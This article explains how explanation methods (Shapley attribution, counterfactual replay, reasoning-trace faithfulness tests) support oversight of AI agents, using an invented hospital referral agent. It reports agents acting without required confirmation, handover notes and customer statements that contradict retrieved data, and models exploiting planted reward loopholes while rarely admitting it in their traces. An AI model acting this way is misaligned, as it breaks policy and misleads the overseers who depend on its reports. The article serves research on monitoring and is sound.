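# Explainability for monitoring AI agents: recourse, sensitivity auditing and root-cause analysis

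## Agents, monitoring and kinds of explanation

Explainability, or explainable AI, is the study of how to account for an AI system's behaviour in terms a person can follow. Researchers developed most of its methods for models that take one input and return one output, such as a risk score for a loan application. AI agents instead carry out a task over many steps, using databases, search engines and other software. The people monitoring them may see that something has gone wrong without knowing what to do about it.

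Explanations might help an overseer, the person or team responsible for watching an agent and intervening. They could identify a feasible change that would give an affected patient or customer a different outcome, which the literature calls recourse. They could show which words or facts in the input change what the agent does, and a planned test of this kind is called a sensitivity audit. They could also help trace a bad run to its root cause, the condition whose removal would stop the problem from recurring.

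In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) use "interpretability" for insight into a model's internal mechanisms, which mostly serves developers and auditors, and "explainability" for reasons that users receive after the fact. They concede that many authors treat the two words as synonyms. For monitoring, it is useful to define explainability broadly enough to cover both, since an overseer may need evidence from inside the model as well as a readable account.

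### Agents and runs

In this field, an agent is a system that uses a language model to pursue a task by repeatedly observing, reasoning and acting through tools. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the reasoning core, around which developers add memory, tools and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model.

A run, which many papers call a trajectory, is one complete sequence of an agent's states, actions and observations. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a sequence of triples $(s_t, a_t, o_t)$, one for each step $t$ from 0 onwards, followed by a final state $s_T$. At step $t$, $s_t$ is the agent's internal state (its plan and memory), $a_t$ is the action it takes, which may be a tool call, and $o_t$ is the result it observes. Each observation feeds into the next state,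 so an early error can affect every later step. For this reason, the paper defines success and failure for the whole run rather than for any single decision.

Consider an invented agent that handles referral letters for a hospital. It works in seven steps:

1. It reads the letter.
2. It fetches the patient's record.
3. It extracts the symptoms.
4. It consults a clinical guideline.
5. It scores the urgency of the case.
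6. It asks a clinician to sign off any score from 40 up to but not including 60.
7. It books an appointment.

A score of 60 or more gets an urgent slot. In one faulty run of this invented agent, step 2 returns an old record without a blood result, and the score is 52. The request for sign-off times out, but step 6 records it as approved, and step 7 books a routine slot.

In the notation above, the request is an action and the timeout is an observation. The false "approved" is part of the state that follows, in which the agent's picture of the world no longer matches the world. Chaduvula and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a state-tracking failure. They had a language model judge the logs of an agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks, and it flagged such failures in 52.6% of the unsuccessful runs and 19.4% of the successful ones. This is a correlation in a small sample, but nearly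 one in five successful runs was flagged, so a good result is weak evidence of a sound process.

### Monitoring, task failure and deviation

Monitoring means watching an agent's behaviour to notice when someone should step in. Raza and colleagues describe it as happening while the agent operates and using the agent's reasoning traces, plans, tool calls and state. The US standards agency NIST divides the monitoring of AI systems in use into six categories in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). One of them, functionality monitoring, checks whether the system still works as intended.

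An agent can fall short of working "as intended" in two ways. It fails at its task when it does not reach the goal. It deviates when it breaks a stated safety rule or goes beyond the authorised scope of the task, whether or not it reaches the goal. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a set of 375 tests for agents that work in a web browser, includes typical rules, such as that an agent must ask before it deletes a customer record and that a sales assistant may not open financial reports.

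An agent can deviate from policy without failing its task. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. One customer wanted to move a business-class booking to a cheaper economy flight the next day, with the refund going to a travel certificate. The booking system rejected the certificate. The agent, running on the model Kimi-K2-Thinking, then sent the $2,580 refund to the customer's gift card without asking, although policy required explicit confirmation before any financial action. The run earned full marks because the final database matched the expected one. The customer's script made the gift card acceptable, but the agent still broke policy by not asking first.

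An agent can also fail a task without deviating. Levy and colleagues include a rule that the agent should report the blockage and halt when a maintenance pop-up blocks the page. An agent that does so leaves the task undone but breaks no rule. A monitor that tracks only completed tasks would count this run as a failure and the refund as a success.

Both benchmarks suggest the gap is large. Levy and colleagues tested three openly available web agents, which completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a policy. The rate of completion without a violation fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Cao and colleagues found violations in 27% to 78% of the successes they examined, depending on the model and the type of customer service. GPT-5 was at the low end and Mistral-Large-3 at the high end.

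The 27–78% range should be read with caution, partly because a language model did the judging. The authors checked all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed about 94% of them, so few of those flags were false alarms, but this check did not measure how many cases the model missed. The range also mixes deviations with ordinary mistakes, because the authors count a wrong price or an unanswered question as a violation.

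The invented referral run contains both kinds of problem. The agent deviated when it booked an appointment on a score of 52 without a clinician's approval. Using the old record broke none of the agent's stated rules, but it meant the score omitted an important result. The run would have passed a check that covered only whether the patient had an appointment.

### Log, explanation and justification

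A log records what happened, in order. An explanation gives the reason it happened. A justification is an argument that it was right by some standard, such as a hospital's rules. For step 6 of the invented run, the log contains a request, a timeout and the entry "approved". An explanation would give the reason approval followed a timeout. No justification is available, because the hospital's rule requires a clinician and none answered.

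Logs also contain the agent's own statements, which can be false. In one GPT-5 run that Cao and colleagues describe, the airline's database listed a customer as a "regular" member, although she claimed to be Gold. The agent's handover note to human staff still described her as Gold. Both entries are in the log, but a reader who saw only the note would have assumed her Gold status had been checked.

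For this reason Cao and colleagues separate a log of tool calls from what they call a procedure, which adds the policies in force and the relations between what the agent saw, told the user and did. They run four comparisons:

- what the agent told the user against the data it had retrieved
- what it said about policy against the policy itself
- its actions against the policy
- its claims about its actions against the actions

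The third of these, a test of justification, flags the referral agent's booking. It needs a written policy, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover unwritten professional norms.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents software that turns an agent's long log into a step-by-step report and a plain-language account. The software splits the user's goal into separate requirements. For each one, it tracks whether the agent acts as if the requirement were met, whether the agent's own notes support the conclusion that it was, and whether anything from outside the agent supports that conclusion. Vineis and colleagues state that they do not assess whether the final answer is correct.

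In the invented run, the agent acts as if the requirement that a clinician has approved the score were met, but the only evidence for this is the agent's own entry. Vineis and colleagues label that combination "self grounded" and place it among the cases in which behaviour matches the available evidence. An overseer would learn from such a report that the approval rested on the agent's word alone, but would still need the hospital's rule to call it a breach.

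### Four kinds of explanation

Zhu and colleagues distinguish models that are transparent by design from post hoc methods, which explain an existing opaque model without changing it. People who oversee language-model agents rely mostly on post hoc methods and the text the model writes as it works. These explanations fall into four kinds, and each requires different evidence.

**Attribution.** An attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defines the common local form as a list of numbers, one per input feature, that explains a single prediction. For the referral agent, the features could be words in the letter and entries in the record, and the output could be the urgency score. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that with agents the question becomes why they chose this action now over the alternatives.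 The scores therefore mean little without a record of the agent's state and the tools it could have used.

A **counterfactual** is a statement of what the system would have done if a specified thing had been different. For a single prediction, researchers usually look for the smallest change to the input that alters the output. For an agent, the change can come at any step, such as a different tool call or plan. An overseer can test a counterfactual by replay, running the agent again from a recorded point with the change in place. Here is an example: "With the blood result in the record, the invented agent would have booked an urgent slot." This counterfactual becomes useful for recourse if somebody can supply the result.

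A **reasoning trace**, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an action. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read and is often available without extra work. Chaduvula and colleagues caution that traces are self-reported and can differ from what drove the behaviour, which is the problem of faithfulness. A trace can also differ from what the agent tells people. In the refund case above, the agent told the customer that a flight left at 5 pm when the booking system had returned 11 pm, although Cao and colleagues report that its reasoning trace had the correct time.

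**Measurement of internal activity.** A language model computes with large arrays of numbers, which researchers can measure directly. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether these numbers encode a given concept. For the invented agent, a probe might test whether the model at step 5 represents "no blood result on file" differently from "normal blood result". A positive result would show that the information was present, but not that the model used it. Researchers who study circuits try to identify the parts of the network that cause a behaviour. Both methods need access to the model's internals, and Chaduvula and colleagues note that such methods explain one pass through the model at a time, whereas a run contains many.

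### The Shapley value, worked on the referral case

Attribution needs a rule for dividing credit when several factors act together. The most popular is the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide the cost of a service among the people who share it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses it to unify six earlier attribution methods in one family, called SHAP.

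Let $N$ be the set of factors, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the factors in the group $S$ have changed. The share of factor $i$ is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The last bracket is the change in the output when factor $i$ is added once the changes in group $S$ are already in place. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes an equivalent procedure, which adds the factors one at a time in a random order and takes the average change in the output that each one brings.

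Suppose the overseer of the invented agent suspects that the word "anxious" in the letter and the missing blood result contributed to the faulty run. She replays the run, changing each factor separately and then both together.

| Change to the faulty run | Urgency score |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| Delete "anxious" | 61 |
| Add the blood result | 64 |
| Make both changes | 67 |

Two factors have two possible orders, each with a weight of one half. The deletion raises the score by 9 points if it comes first (52 to 61) and by 3 if it comes second (64 to 67), so its share is the average, 6. The blood result raises the score by 12 points if it comes first (52 to 64) and by 6 if it comes second (61 to 67), so its share is 9. The two shares add up to the full change of 15 points.

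Separately, the changes are worth 9 and 12 points, or 21 in total, but together they are worth only 15. The 6 points of overlap belong to neither factor alone, so the Shapley rule splits them evenly, taking 3 from each. This even split follows a convention about fairness and doesn't show how the model works.

The result also depends on which value replaces an absent factor. The calculation above uses the value from the faulty run, an approach that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. Other versions average the output over training data and can give very different results. In a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten inputs, Sundararajan and Najmi found that one averaging version still gave those seven some of the credit, while Baseline Shapley gave them none.

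The number of replays also limits this method, because every combination of factors requires its own. Two factors need four replays and twenty need more than a million, so practical tools estimate the shares from a sample of combinations. An agent that gives varying answers to the same input requires still more replays, because each score in the table must be an average over several.

The overseer must also decide which output to divide among the factors. All three altered runs score at least 60, so either change alone would have given the patient an urgent slot. If she counts a routine slot as 0 and an urgent one as 1, the same formula gives each factor one half, and the blood result no longer has a larger share than the word. The false approval at step 6 gets no share in either calculation because she did not include it as a factor.

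## The argument that monitoring agents requires explanations

An overseer could watch an agent without asking why it acts as it does. She could count broken rules, limit what the agent may do and switch it off when something looks wrong. The argument that she needs explanations as well, pieced together from several papers, runs as follows:

1. An error in a run can stay hidden for several steps, so an alarm that waits for the outcome comes late.
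2. To choose between stopping the agent, repairing it and compensating the people it has harmed, the overseer must know the cause.
3. Explanation tools can supply that cause accurately and in time.

Therefore monitoring agents requires explanation tools. Strictly, the conclusion needs one more assumption, which is that nothing simpler would supply the cause.

### Hidden errors and late alarms

Zhu and colleagues sketch how an error spreads through a run. An agent misreads something at step $t$. The mistake narrows its reasoning at $t+2$, affects its choice of tool at $t+4$ and produces a visible failure only at $t+7$. Explaining the last action alone would not help much, because by then the agent may be acting sensibly on false information.

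Other researchers describe the same problem. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper on how agents use tools, points out that some actions have consequences that become visible only after execution, and that logs arrive only after the model has acted. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, distinguish failures in one piece of output from failures of the whole run.

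In the hypothetical referral run, five steps separate the old record from the wrong booking, and an alarm that monitors the outcome might never go off.

It is less clear how common long delays are. The steps in Zhu and colleagues' example are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Chaduvula and colleagues describe failures on airline tasks as developing slowly, with early steps that look reasonable while inconsistencies build up. However, their published figures record only whether a problem occurred during a run, not when it began.

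Late alarms are also a reason to check earlier, which an overseer can do without explanations. For example, a rule that rejects referrals without a recent blood result would have stopped the invented run at step 2. But somebody has to foresee an error to write a rule against it, so the case for explanations is stronger for errors that nobody foresaw.

### The case for doing without explanations

The opposing view is that an overseer can do without explanations if the agent has performed well in tests, has narrow permissions and stops automatically when it breaks a rule. The argument about testing has a long history in medicine. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reviews the dispute over whether software that advises clinicians must be explainable. Sceptics of explainability argue that clinicians care more about getting information from a trustworthy source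 than about understanding how the source produced it, so sufficiently accurate and validated outputs matter more than explained ones.

Healthcare already relies heavily on restricting agents. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 20 stakeholders, reports that vendors promote healthcare agents as autonomous, but in practice the agents work under near-total human oversight for reasons of safety, regulation and liability. These findings do not show that restriction is enough.

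Amann and colleagues examine a case that partly supports both sides. Software in Copenhagen analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of these cases unaided. In a retrospective study, the software detected more cases than dispatchers did, and detected them faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who saw the alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who did not, because they rarely acted adequately on the alerts.

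Amann and colleagues suspect that the dispatchers did not trust the software. It raised many false alarms and did not show which words had triggered an alert, so a dispatcher who disagreed with an alert could only obey or ignore it. An overseer who receives an alarm about an agent without an explanation is in much the same position. The trial shows that software with good test results failed to change what dispatchers did. It did not include alerts with explanations, so it is unclear whether those would have succeeded.

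A defender of automatic stops could reply that the person should be left out of the decision. Amann and colleagues acknowledge that patients might do better if dispatchers had no part in it. They also cite experiments in which people who used a transparent model were worse at noticing its errors, possibly because they had too much information to process.

Each of the three safeguards has limits, however:

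- **Tested performance** holds for conditions like those in the test. Amann and colleagues would want the Copenhagen software to cope with every dialect and accent in Denmark before wider trials.
- **Narrow permissions** do not prevent the misuse of a permission the agent needs. The invented agent must be able to book routine slots. The hospital could make the booking system demand a clinician's signature, which would have prevented the deviation, but the clinician would still have seen a score based on an old record.
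- **Automatic stops** have costs of their own. While the referral agent is off, patients wait, and someone must decide when to turn it on again.

### Which decisions need a cause

The claim that an overseer must know the cause is too broad as it stands. For the invented agent, it depends on the decision:

| Decision | What the overseer needs | Is the cause necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Block a booking that lacks approval | The rule and the clinician's own record | No |
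| Suspend the agent after repeated breaches | A count of breaches | No |
| Give this patient the right slot | The current record and a clinician's judgement | No |
| Find other patients affected | The pattern that the fault leaves in the logs | Usually |
| Run the referral again | Some assurance that the fault will not return | Often |
| Prevent the fault from recurring | The condition that produced it | Usually |

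To stop an agent, an overseer needs a rule and evidence that the agent broke it. To compensate someone, the overseer needs the facts about the person harmed, although knowing what went wrong makes it much easier to find everyone else who was harmed. Repairing the agent depends most on knowing the cause, but even then the overseer may be able to do without it, for example by restoring an earlier version that worked.

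Stopping an agent is also more urgent than repairing it. A booking has to be blocked within moments, but an engineer can spend days on a repair if the agent is safely off. Explanation tools therefore do not have to be as fast as the argument suggests, provided that something else stops the agent.

Explanations may not be necessary for every repair either. The log of the invented run shows a timeout followed by "approved", and an engineer who reads those two lines will know to inspect the code for step 6. The log is less helpful for understanding why the letter and the old record produced a score of 52. To find out, she would need to replay the step with changes or use one of the methods that follow.

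### Shapley values and the parts of an agent

The most popular explanation tool, the Shapley value, has difficulty supplying the cause. It needs an output for every combination of factors, as in the two-factor example above. Zhu and colleagues argue that this makes it a poor fit for agents if the factors are the agent's own parts: perception, planning, reasoning and tool use. Four parts have $2^4 = 16$ combinations, and because each part needs what another supplies, most of these combinations either have no defined result or fail trivially.

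These are two separate problems. Suppose first that every incomplete agent simply fails. Then $v(N) = 1$ for the full set of $n$ parts and $v(S) = 0$ for every smaller group. A part makes a difference only when it joins last, which happens in one order out of $n$, so

$$s_i = \frac{(n-1)!\,0!}{n!}\,(1-0) = \frac{1}{n}$$

For any agent with four essential parts, the Shapley value exists, but it gives each part a quarter, whatever went wrong in a particular run. Zhu and colleagues are therefore right that it cannot find the fault. Their other objection, that the parts multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them, is weaker because the Shapley value does not assume that effects add up. In the earlier example, it divided an overlap of 6 points between two factors.

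The other problem is that removing a part can leave nothing to run, as when a scoring step has no letter to score. Then $v(S)$ is undefined and the calculation cannot start. An investigator can avoid this by replacing a suspect part with a corrected one instead of removing it. For the invented run, she might try two repairs: fetching the current record, and recording a timeout as "not approved". She scores the outcome as 1 if the booking is made without approval and 0 otherwise.

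| Repair | What happens | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Score 52, false approval, routine slot | 1 |
| Current record only | Score 64, urgent slot, no approval required | 0 |
| Timeout handling only | Score 52, no approval, no booking | 0 |
| Both | Score 64, urgent slot, no approval required | 0 |

Every combination now has a value, and each repair gets half the credit. But the two repairs are not equally good, so a fair division of credit for one run does not identify the root cause. If the hospital only fixes the record, the next patient who scores 52 and whose request times out will get another false approval.

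The objection is much weaker against attribution over words within a single step. If the overseer deletes "anxious" from the letter, the model still has a letter to score, and the same is true for most combinations of deletions. Zhu and colleagues accept that Shapley values work well for a classifier's input features, and that existing methods still work on an agent's separate components. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, treats SHAP and LIME as starting points. LIME fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour around a single input. In the review, a "feature" could be a part of the agent's input or a signal from another agent.

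Some words in an agent's input are essential. Asking which tool the agent would choose makes little sense without the list of available tools. Deleting "no" from "no blood result" leaves a claim that the result exists. An investigator can handle such cases by changing whole facts instead of single words.

A larger limit is that attribution for one step explains only that step. At step 5 it might show that the missing blood result lowered the urgency score, but it could not show why step 2 fetched an old record. Zhu and colleagues add that explanations of different components have no common unit. One may mark pixels in an image, another may mark words, and a log lists actions, so the overseer cannot compare a misreading with a bad choice of tool on the same scale. In a busy service with overlapping requests, a failure may also come with thousands of these partial explanations. Zhu and colleagues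 argue for all of these points but do not test them in an experiment.

### A test on job postings, airline tasks and web tasks

Chaduvula and colleagues went further and ran experiments with both attribution and diagnosis from logs. They began with two small classifiers that sorted job postings into IT and non-IT, a logistic regression on word frequencies and a small neural network. Attribution gave sensible results, with "software" pushing a posting towards IT and "accounting" pushing it away.

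They then altered the inputs slightly and measured how closely the ranking of important words stayed the same, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. The logistic regression scored 0.86 and the neural network 0.61. The abstract gives only the higher figure. These scores measure consistency, not accuracy, so a ranking with a high score can still be wrong.

The agent data came from the 50 airline runs mentioned earlier (τ-bench tasks with the model o4-mini) and 33 web research tasks from another benchmark, AssistantBench, with GPT-4.1. A GPT-5 judge read each log and decided whether the run violated each of six rubrics, or written standards of good behaviour. The judge was not told whether the run had succeeded.

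For any one rubric, let $p_F$ be the share of failed runs that violate it and $p_S$ the share of successful runs that do. The first pair of measures is the difference and the ratio of these shares:

$$\Delta_{\text{prev}} = p_F - p_S, \qquad \text{Ratio}_{\text{prev}} = \frac{p_F}{p_S}$$

The second pair does the same for success rates, where $q_V$ is the rate among runs with the violation and $q_N$ the rate among runs without it:

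$$\Delta_{\text{rel}} = q_V - q_N, \qquad \text{RR} = \frac{q_V}{q_N}$$

The airline results were:

| Rubric | Violated in failed runs | Violated in successful runs | Success with violation | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 52.6% | 19.4% | 37.5% | 73.5% |
| Intent alignment | 63.2% | 41.9% | 52.0% | 72.0% |
| Plan adherence | 21.1% | 12.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Error recovery | 68.4% | 67.7% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
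| Tool choice | 26.3% | 29.0% | 64.3% | 61.1% |
| Tool correctness | 31.6% | 45.2% | 70.0% | 56.7% |

State tracking stands out because violations were 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. Runs with a violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without one. The abstract describes this 36-point difference as a 49% reduction in the probability of success, which is correct in relative terms. However, "reduction" suggests that violations caused the lower success rate, which a correlation cannot establish.

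The other rubrics were much less informative. Error recovery violations were equally common in good and bad runs. Agents that broke the rule on using tools correctly succeeded more often than those that followed it. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these agents may have been attempting more complex things.

The paper's counts are also inconsistent. All the percentages in the table fit 19 failures and 31 successes (52.6% is 10 out of 19, and 19.4% is 6 out of 31), but the paper's list of runs has 22 failures and 28 successes. The state-tracking result would probably still hold after a correction. If three runs without the violation were counted as successes but were really failures, the ratio would fall from 2.7 to about 2.1.

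A bigger concern is that the gap could be due to chance. If state tracking were unrelated to success, a gap at least this large would appear about 3 times in 100, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. That would be fairly good evidence if the rubric were the only one tested and had been chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence for the best of six rubrics.

The results from the web tasks support very few conclusions. Only 2 of the 33 runs (6%) succeeded, although the paper lists an accuracy of 17.39% beside that count. The judge found bad tool choices in 48.4% of the failures and in neither success, and Chaduvula and colleagues call these mistakes decisive. But 18 of the 33 runs had no bad tool choices, so two runs picked at random would both be free of them about 29% of the time. Both successful runs violated the rubric on following the user's intent.

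A final experiment combined the two approaches. Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the agent's success on the airline tasks from the six yes-or-no labels, then used SHAP to explain its predictions. Intent alignment had the most influence (0.473), followed by state tracking (0.422) and tool correctness (0.415). These values explain the regression's predictions rather than the agent itself.

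The abstract nevertheless concludes that attribution cannot reliably diagnose failures in runs, whereas the rubrics consistently locate them. The experiments establish neither claim. None of them applied SHAP or LIME to an agent's choice at any step, so they did not test attribution over words. Testing whether the rubrics locate faults requires runs whose faults are already known, but the paper reports no planted faults and no human labels against which to check the judge. Its figures show which kind of rule a run broke, but they do not measure whether the judge could find the right step. Chaduvula and colleagues do acknowledge that the judge's labels are partly subjective and that their conclusions are mainly correlational.

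Zhu and colleagues, some of whom work at the same institute, call for tests on systems with deliberately engineered failures. The argument for explanations lacks this kind of evidence, which benchmarks for locating errors are meant to provide.

### The explanation packet

The more useful part of the paper may be a format. Chaduvula and colleagues propose that an explanation should come in a "minimal explanation packet" with three parts: the explanation, the evidence it refers to, and some sign of whether it is reliable. For the false approval in the invented run, a packet might contain:

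- **Explanation:** the agent treated a timeout as an approval.
- **Evidence:** the request at step 6, the timeout, the entry "approved" and the booking that followed.
- **Verification:** a replay in which the clinician's system answers "not approved" and the agent makes no booking, and another in which it times out again and the agent books.

The packet lets an overseer check a claim without searching the whole log, and see when a claim has no supporting evidence. However, the packet's third part is only as good as the check it contains. If three replays all end in a false approval, they show that the fault is repeatable but not why it happens. The paper lists replay as a form of verification, but its results for agents come only from the rubrics. Determining whether an explanation is faithful to what caused the agent's behavior requires separate tests.

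There is some evidence that people like this kind of link between account and evidence. *Atlas* (2026) describes a workspace that connects the products of a long run to the agent's decisions and the user's goal. In a study, 14 researchers reported that decisions were more transparent and that they felt more confident about what to do next. These are self-reports, and people can become more confident about a cause without being right about it.

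### ATLIS, a layered proposal

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, propose a way to organise explanation across an agent's working life. They call it ATLIS, for Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack. It has five layers:

1. monitoring of the agent's visible behaviour
2. analysis of circuits inside the model
3. methods that connect those circuits to the agent's plans and reasoning
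4. analysis of how several agents work together
5. checks against safety limits

Each layer has tasks at five stages: before deployment, during deployment, in normal operation, during an incident and afterwards. The system is meant to run light monitoring all the time and investigate in depth when something goes wrong. The Vector Institute, the Toronto research centre behind the project, rates the computing needs of the first layer as low and those of full circuit analysis as high.

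Vector Institute's chart of the framework, *Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems*, shows light sampling of the model's internals during normal operation, with full circuits extracted only after an incident. The immediate responses (log, warn, block, shut down) depend on the problem's severity. So even a framework built around explanation lets an overseer stop an agent before anyone knows the cause, with the deeper explanation available later, in time for the repair.

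The abstract of *Position* describes ATLIS as a "blueprint", which is fair because some parts of the framework barely exist yet. Aghzal and colleagues report that research on the internals of language models has almost never dealt with agents, so there are few tested methods for the second and third layers.

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues give the example of a hospital agent whose palliative-care referrals diverge from what they should be. According to their conference slides, the first layer flags a drift in behaviour. The next three trace it to how the agent weights its memory and to a handoff between components. The fifth checks the safety limits and brings in a clinician. The researchers add that methods focused on a single model would miss the problem.

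They give no data for this, such as a log, a replay with the memory weighting corrected, or a comparison with another method, and the project's website labels its hospital case "illustrative". The example shows how the layers are meant to divide the work, but it is not evidence that the layers found a fault in a real agent.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper from the same year, suggests a suitable standard: a method should beat ordinary alternatives, work across different settings and have the intended effect without damaging other abilities. For the palliative-care agent, the ordinary alternative is an engineer who can read the logs and replay the agent's runs. In a fair trial, researchers would plant a known fault in the agent's memory and check whether the team using ATLIS finds it more often or sooner than the engineer does.

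## Whether an explanation reports what moved the agent

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what caused the agent's behaviour. An overseer who acts on an unfaithful explanation may fix the wrong thing, even if the explanation reads well.

Suppose the invented referral agent explains its faulty run by saying, "Routine slot, because the symptoms are mild." This fits the log, in which the letter describes mild symptoms, the score is 52 and the agent booked a routine slot. But in the replays used earlier for the Shapley value, deleting the word "anxious" raised the score to 61, enough for an urgent slot, although every physical symptom stayed the same. The agent's explanation leaves out a word that affected the score, and rereading the log would not reveal this.

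### Plausible, faithful, complete and stable

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with three other properties.

| Property | Question | The "mild symptoms" account |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does a competent reader find it convincing? | Yes |
| Faithfulness | Did the stated cause produce the behaviour? | Unknown until someone changes the symptoms and replays the step |
| Completeness | Does it include every cause that mattered? | No, it omits "anxious" and the missing blood result |
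| Stability | Do similar runs get similar explanations? | Unknown, but the agent could give the same poor reason every time |

An explanation can have some of these properties without the others. "The score was below 60" is faithful and stable, but the overseer learns almost nothing from it. The rank correlations for job postings in the previous section measured only stability.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a measure close to completeness. A language model rates a reasoning trace for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). They found that several leading models of the time did well on both. However, a trace can contain enough reasoning to reach an answer without being the reasoning the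 model used. The invented agent could expand "mild symptoms" into a page of clinical argument that leads to 52 and never mentions the word.

### Changing the cited cause

The most direct test of an explanation is to change the cause it gives:

1. Pick out the cause that the explanation cites.
2. Change that cause and nothing else.
3. Replay the step several times with the change and several times without it.
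4. Compare how often the action differs.

The overseer of the invented agent could rewrite the mild symptoms as severe ones. If the score stayed at 52, the agent's account would be doubtful. If it rose, the symptoms would be a cause of the score, but there could be others.

A negative result can also mislead. If the letter contained both "anxious" and "worried", and either was enough to lower the score, deleting only one would not change the score. The overseer would have to delete both to discover that the agent responds to such words.

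Researchers apply the same test to the reasoning trace. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents* compares an agent's original trace with an edited trace and with no trace, to measure whether particular written steps change the chance that the available evidence supports the final answer. If an answer stays the same whatever the trace contains, the trace did not influence it.

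How much a model relies on its trace depends on its training. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues studied problems that need common sense or loose analysis rather than calculation. Models trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model relied heavily on their traces. Other reasoning models, and models trained to follow instructions, often used the trace to justify an answer they had already reached.

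Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that a trace can steer an answer without being faithful. In the referral case, suppose the word "anxious" leads the model to write "the symptoms sound mild", and that sentence leads it to give a score of 52. Editing the sentence would change the score, so the trace would pass the test. But the trace doesn't contain the word that started the chain, and an overseer who trusted it would look for a fault in how the agent grades symptoms.

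### Planting a known cause

Changing the cited cause can only check causes that somebody has already named. To find out what explanations leave out, researchers plant a cause themselves and see whether it turns up:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer moves to the one in the hint.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

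Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer placed in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

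They also examined reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. Rewarding correct answers made traces more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. They then trained models on tasks with a planted loophole that rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases. The percentages are out of date because the models are old, but the method is still in use.

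A low rate of acknowledgement is informative only if the hints had an effect, because a model that ignores every hint leaves nothing out by not mentioning them. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis* therefore measures susceptibility and acknowledgement separately on school mathematics problems. Susceptibility is whether a planted hint makes a previously correct answer wrong, and acknowledgement is whether the trace refers to the hint.

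Chance is a further complication, because a model that varies its answers will sometimes land on the hinted one anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. Let $X=1$ when the planted change is present and $Y=1$ when the outcome of interest occurs (in the paper, passing a task). Let $Z=1$ when a monitor, here a second model that reads the trace, attributes the outcome to the change. The effect of the change, and the smallest share of outcomes that it must have caused, are

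$$\mathrm{TE} = P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}0), \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{TE}}{P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1)}$$

and the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{P(Z{=}1 \mid X{=}1, Y{=}1)}{R},\ 1\right)$$

Suppose the overseer gives the invented agent 100 copies of a referral letter with the word "anxious" and 100 copies without it. The agent books 90 routine slots with the word and 60 without. The effect is 0.30, so the word accounts for at least 30 of the 90 routine slots, and $R$ is 30/90, or one third. If the monitor attributes the booking to the word in 12 of those 90 runs, the score is $(12/90)/(1/3) = 0.4$.

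This is fairer than expecting the word to appear in all 90 traces. But a monitor that named the word as the cause every time would score a perfect 1, so the measure must be paired with a count of false alarms. It also cannot show whether the word made the difference in those 12 runs.

An explanation can leave something out without being false. A model that has seen a hinted answer to a mathematics problem may still work through the problem, and its trace may accurately record that work without mentioning the hint. The omission matters to an overseer when the missing factor is the one she needed to change.

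### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

If an explanation captures what drives an agent, it should help a reader predict what the agent will do in new cases. A fair test needs two groups of readers. Both see the same past decisions, but only one sees the explanations, and both then predict the agent's actions in cases they have not seen. The difference in their accuracy measures how much the explanations helped.

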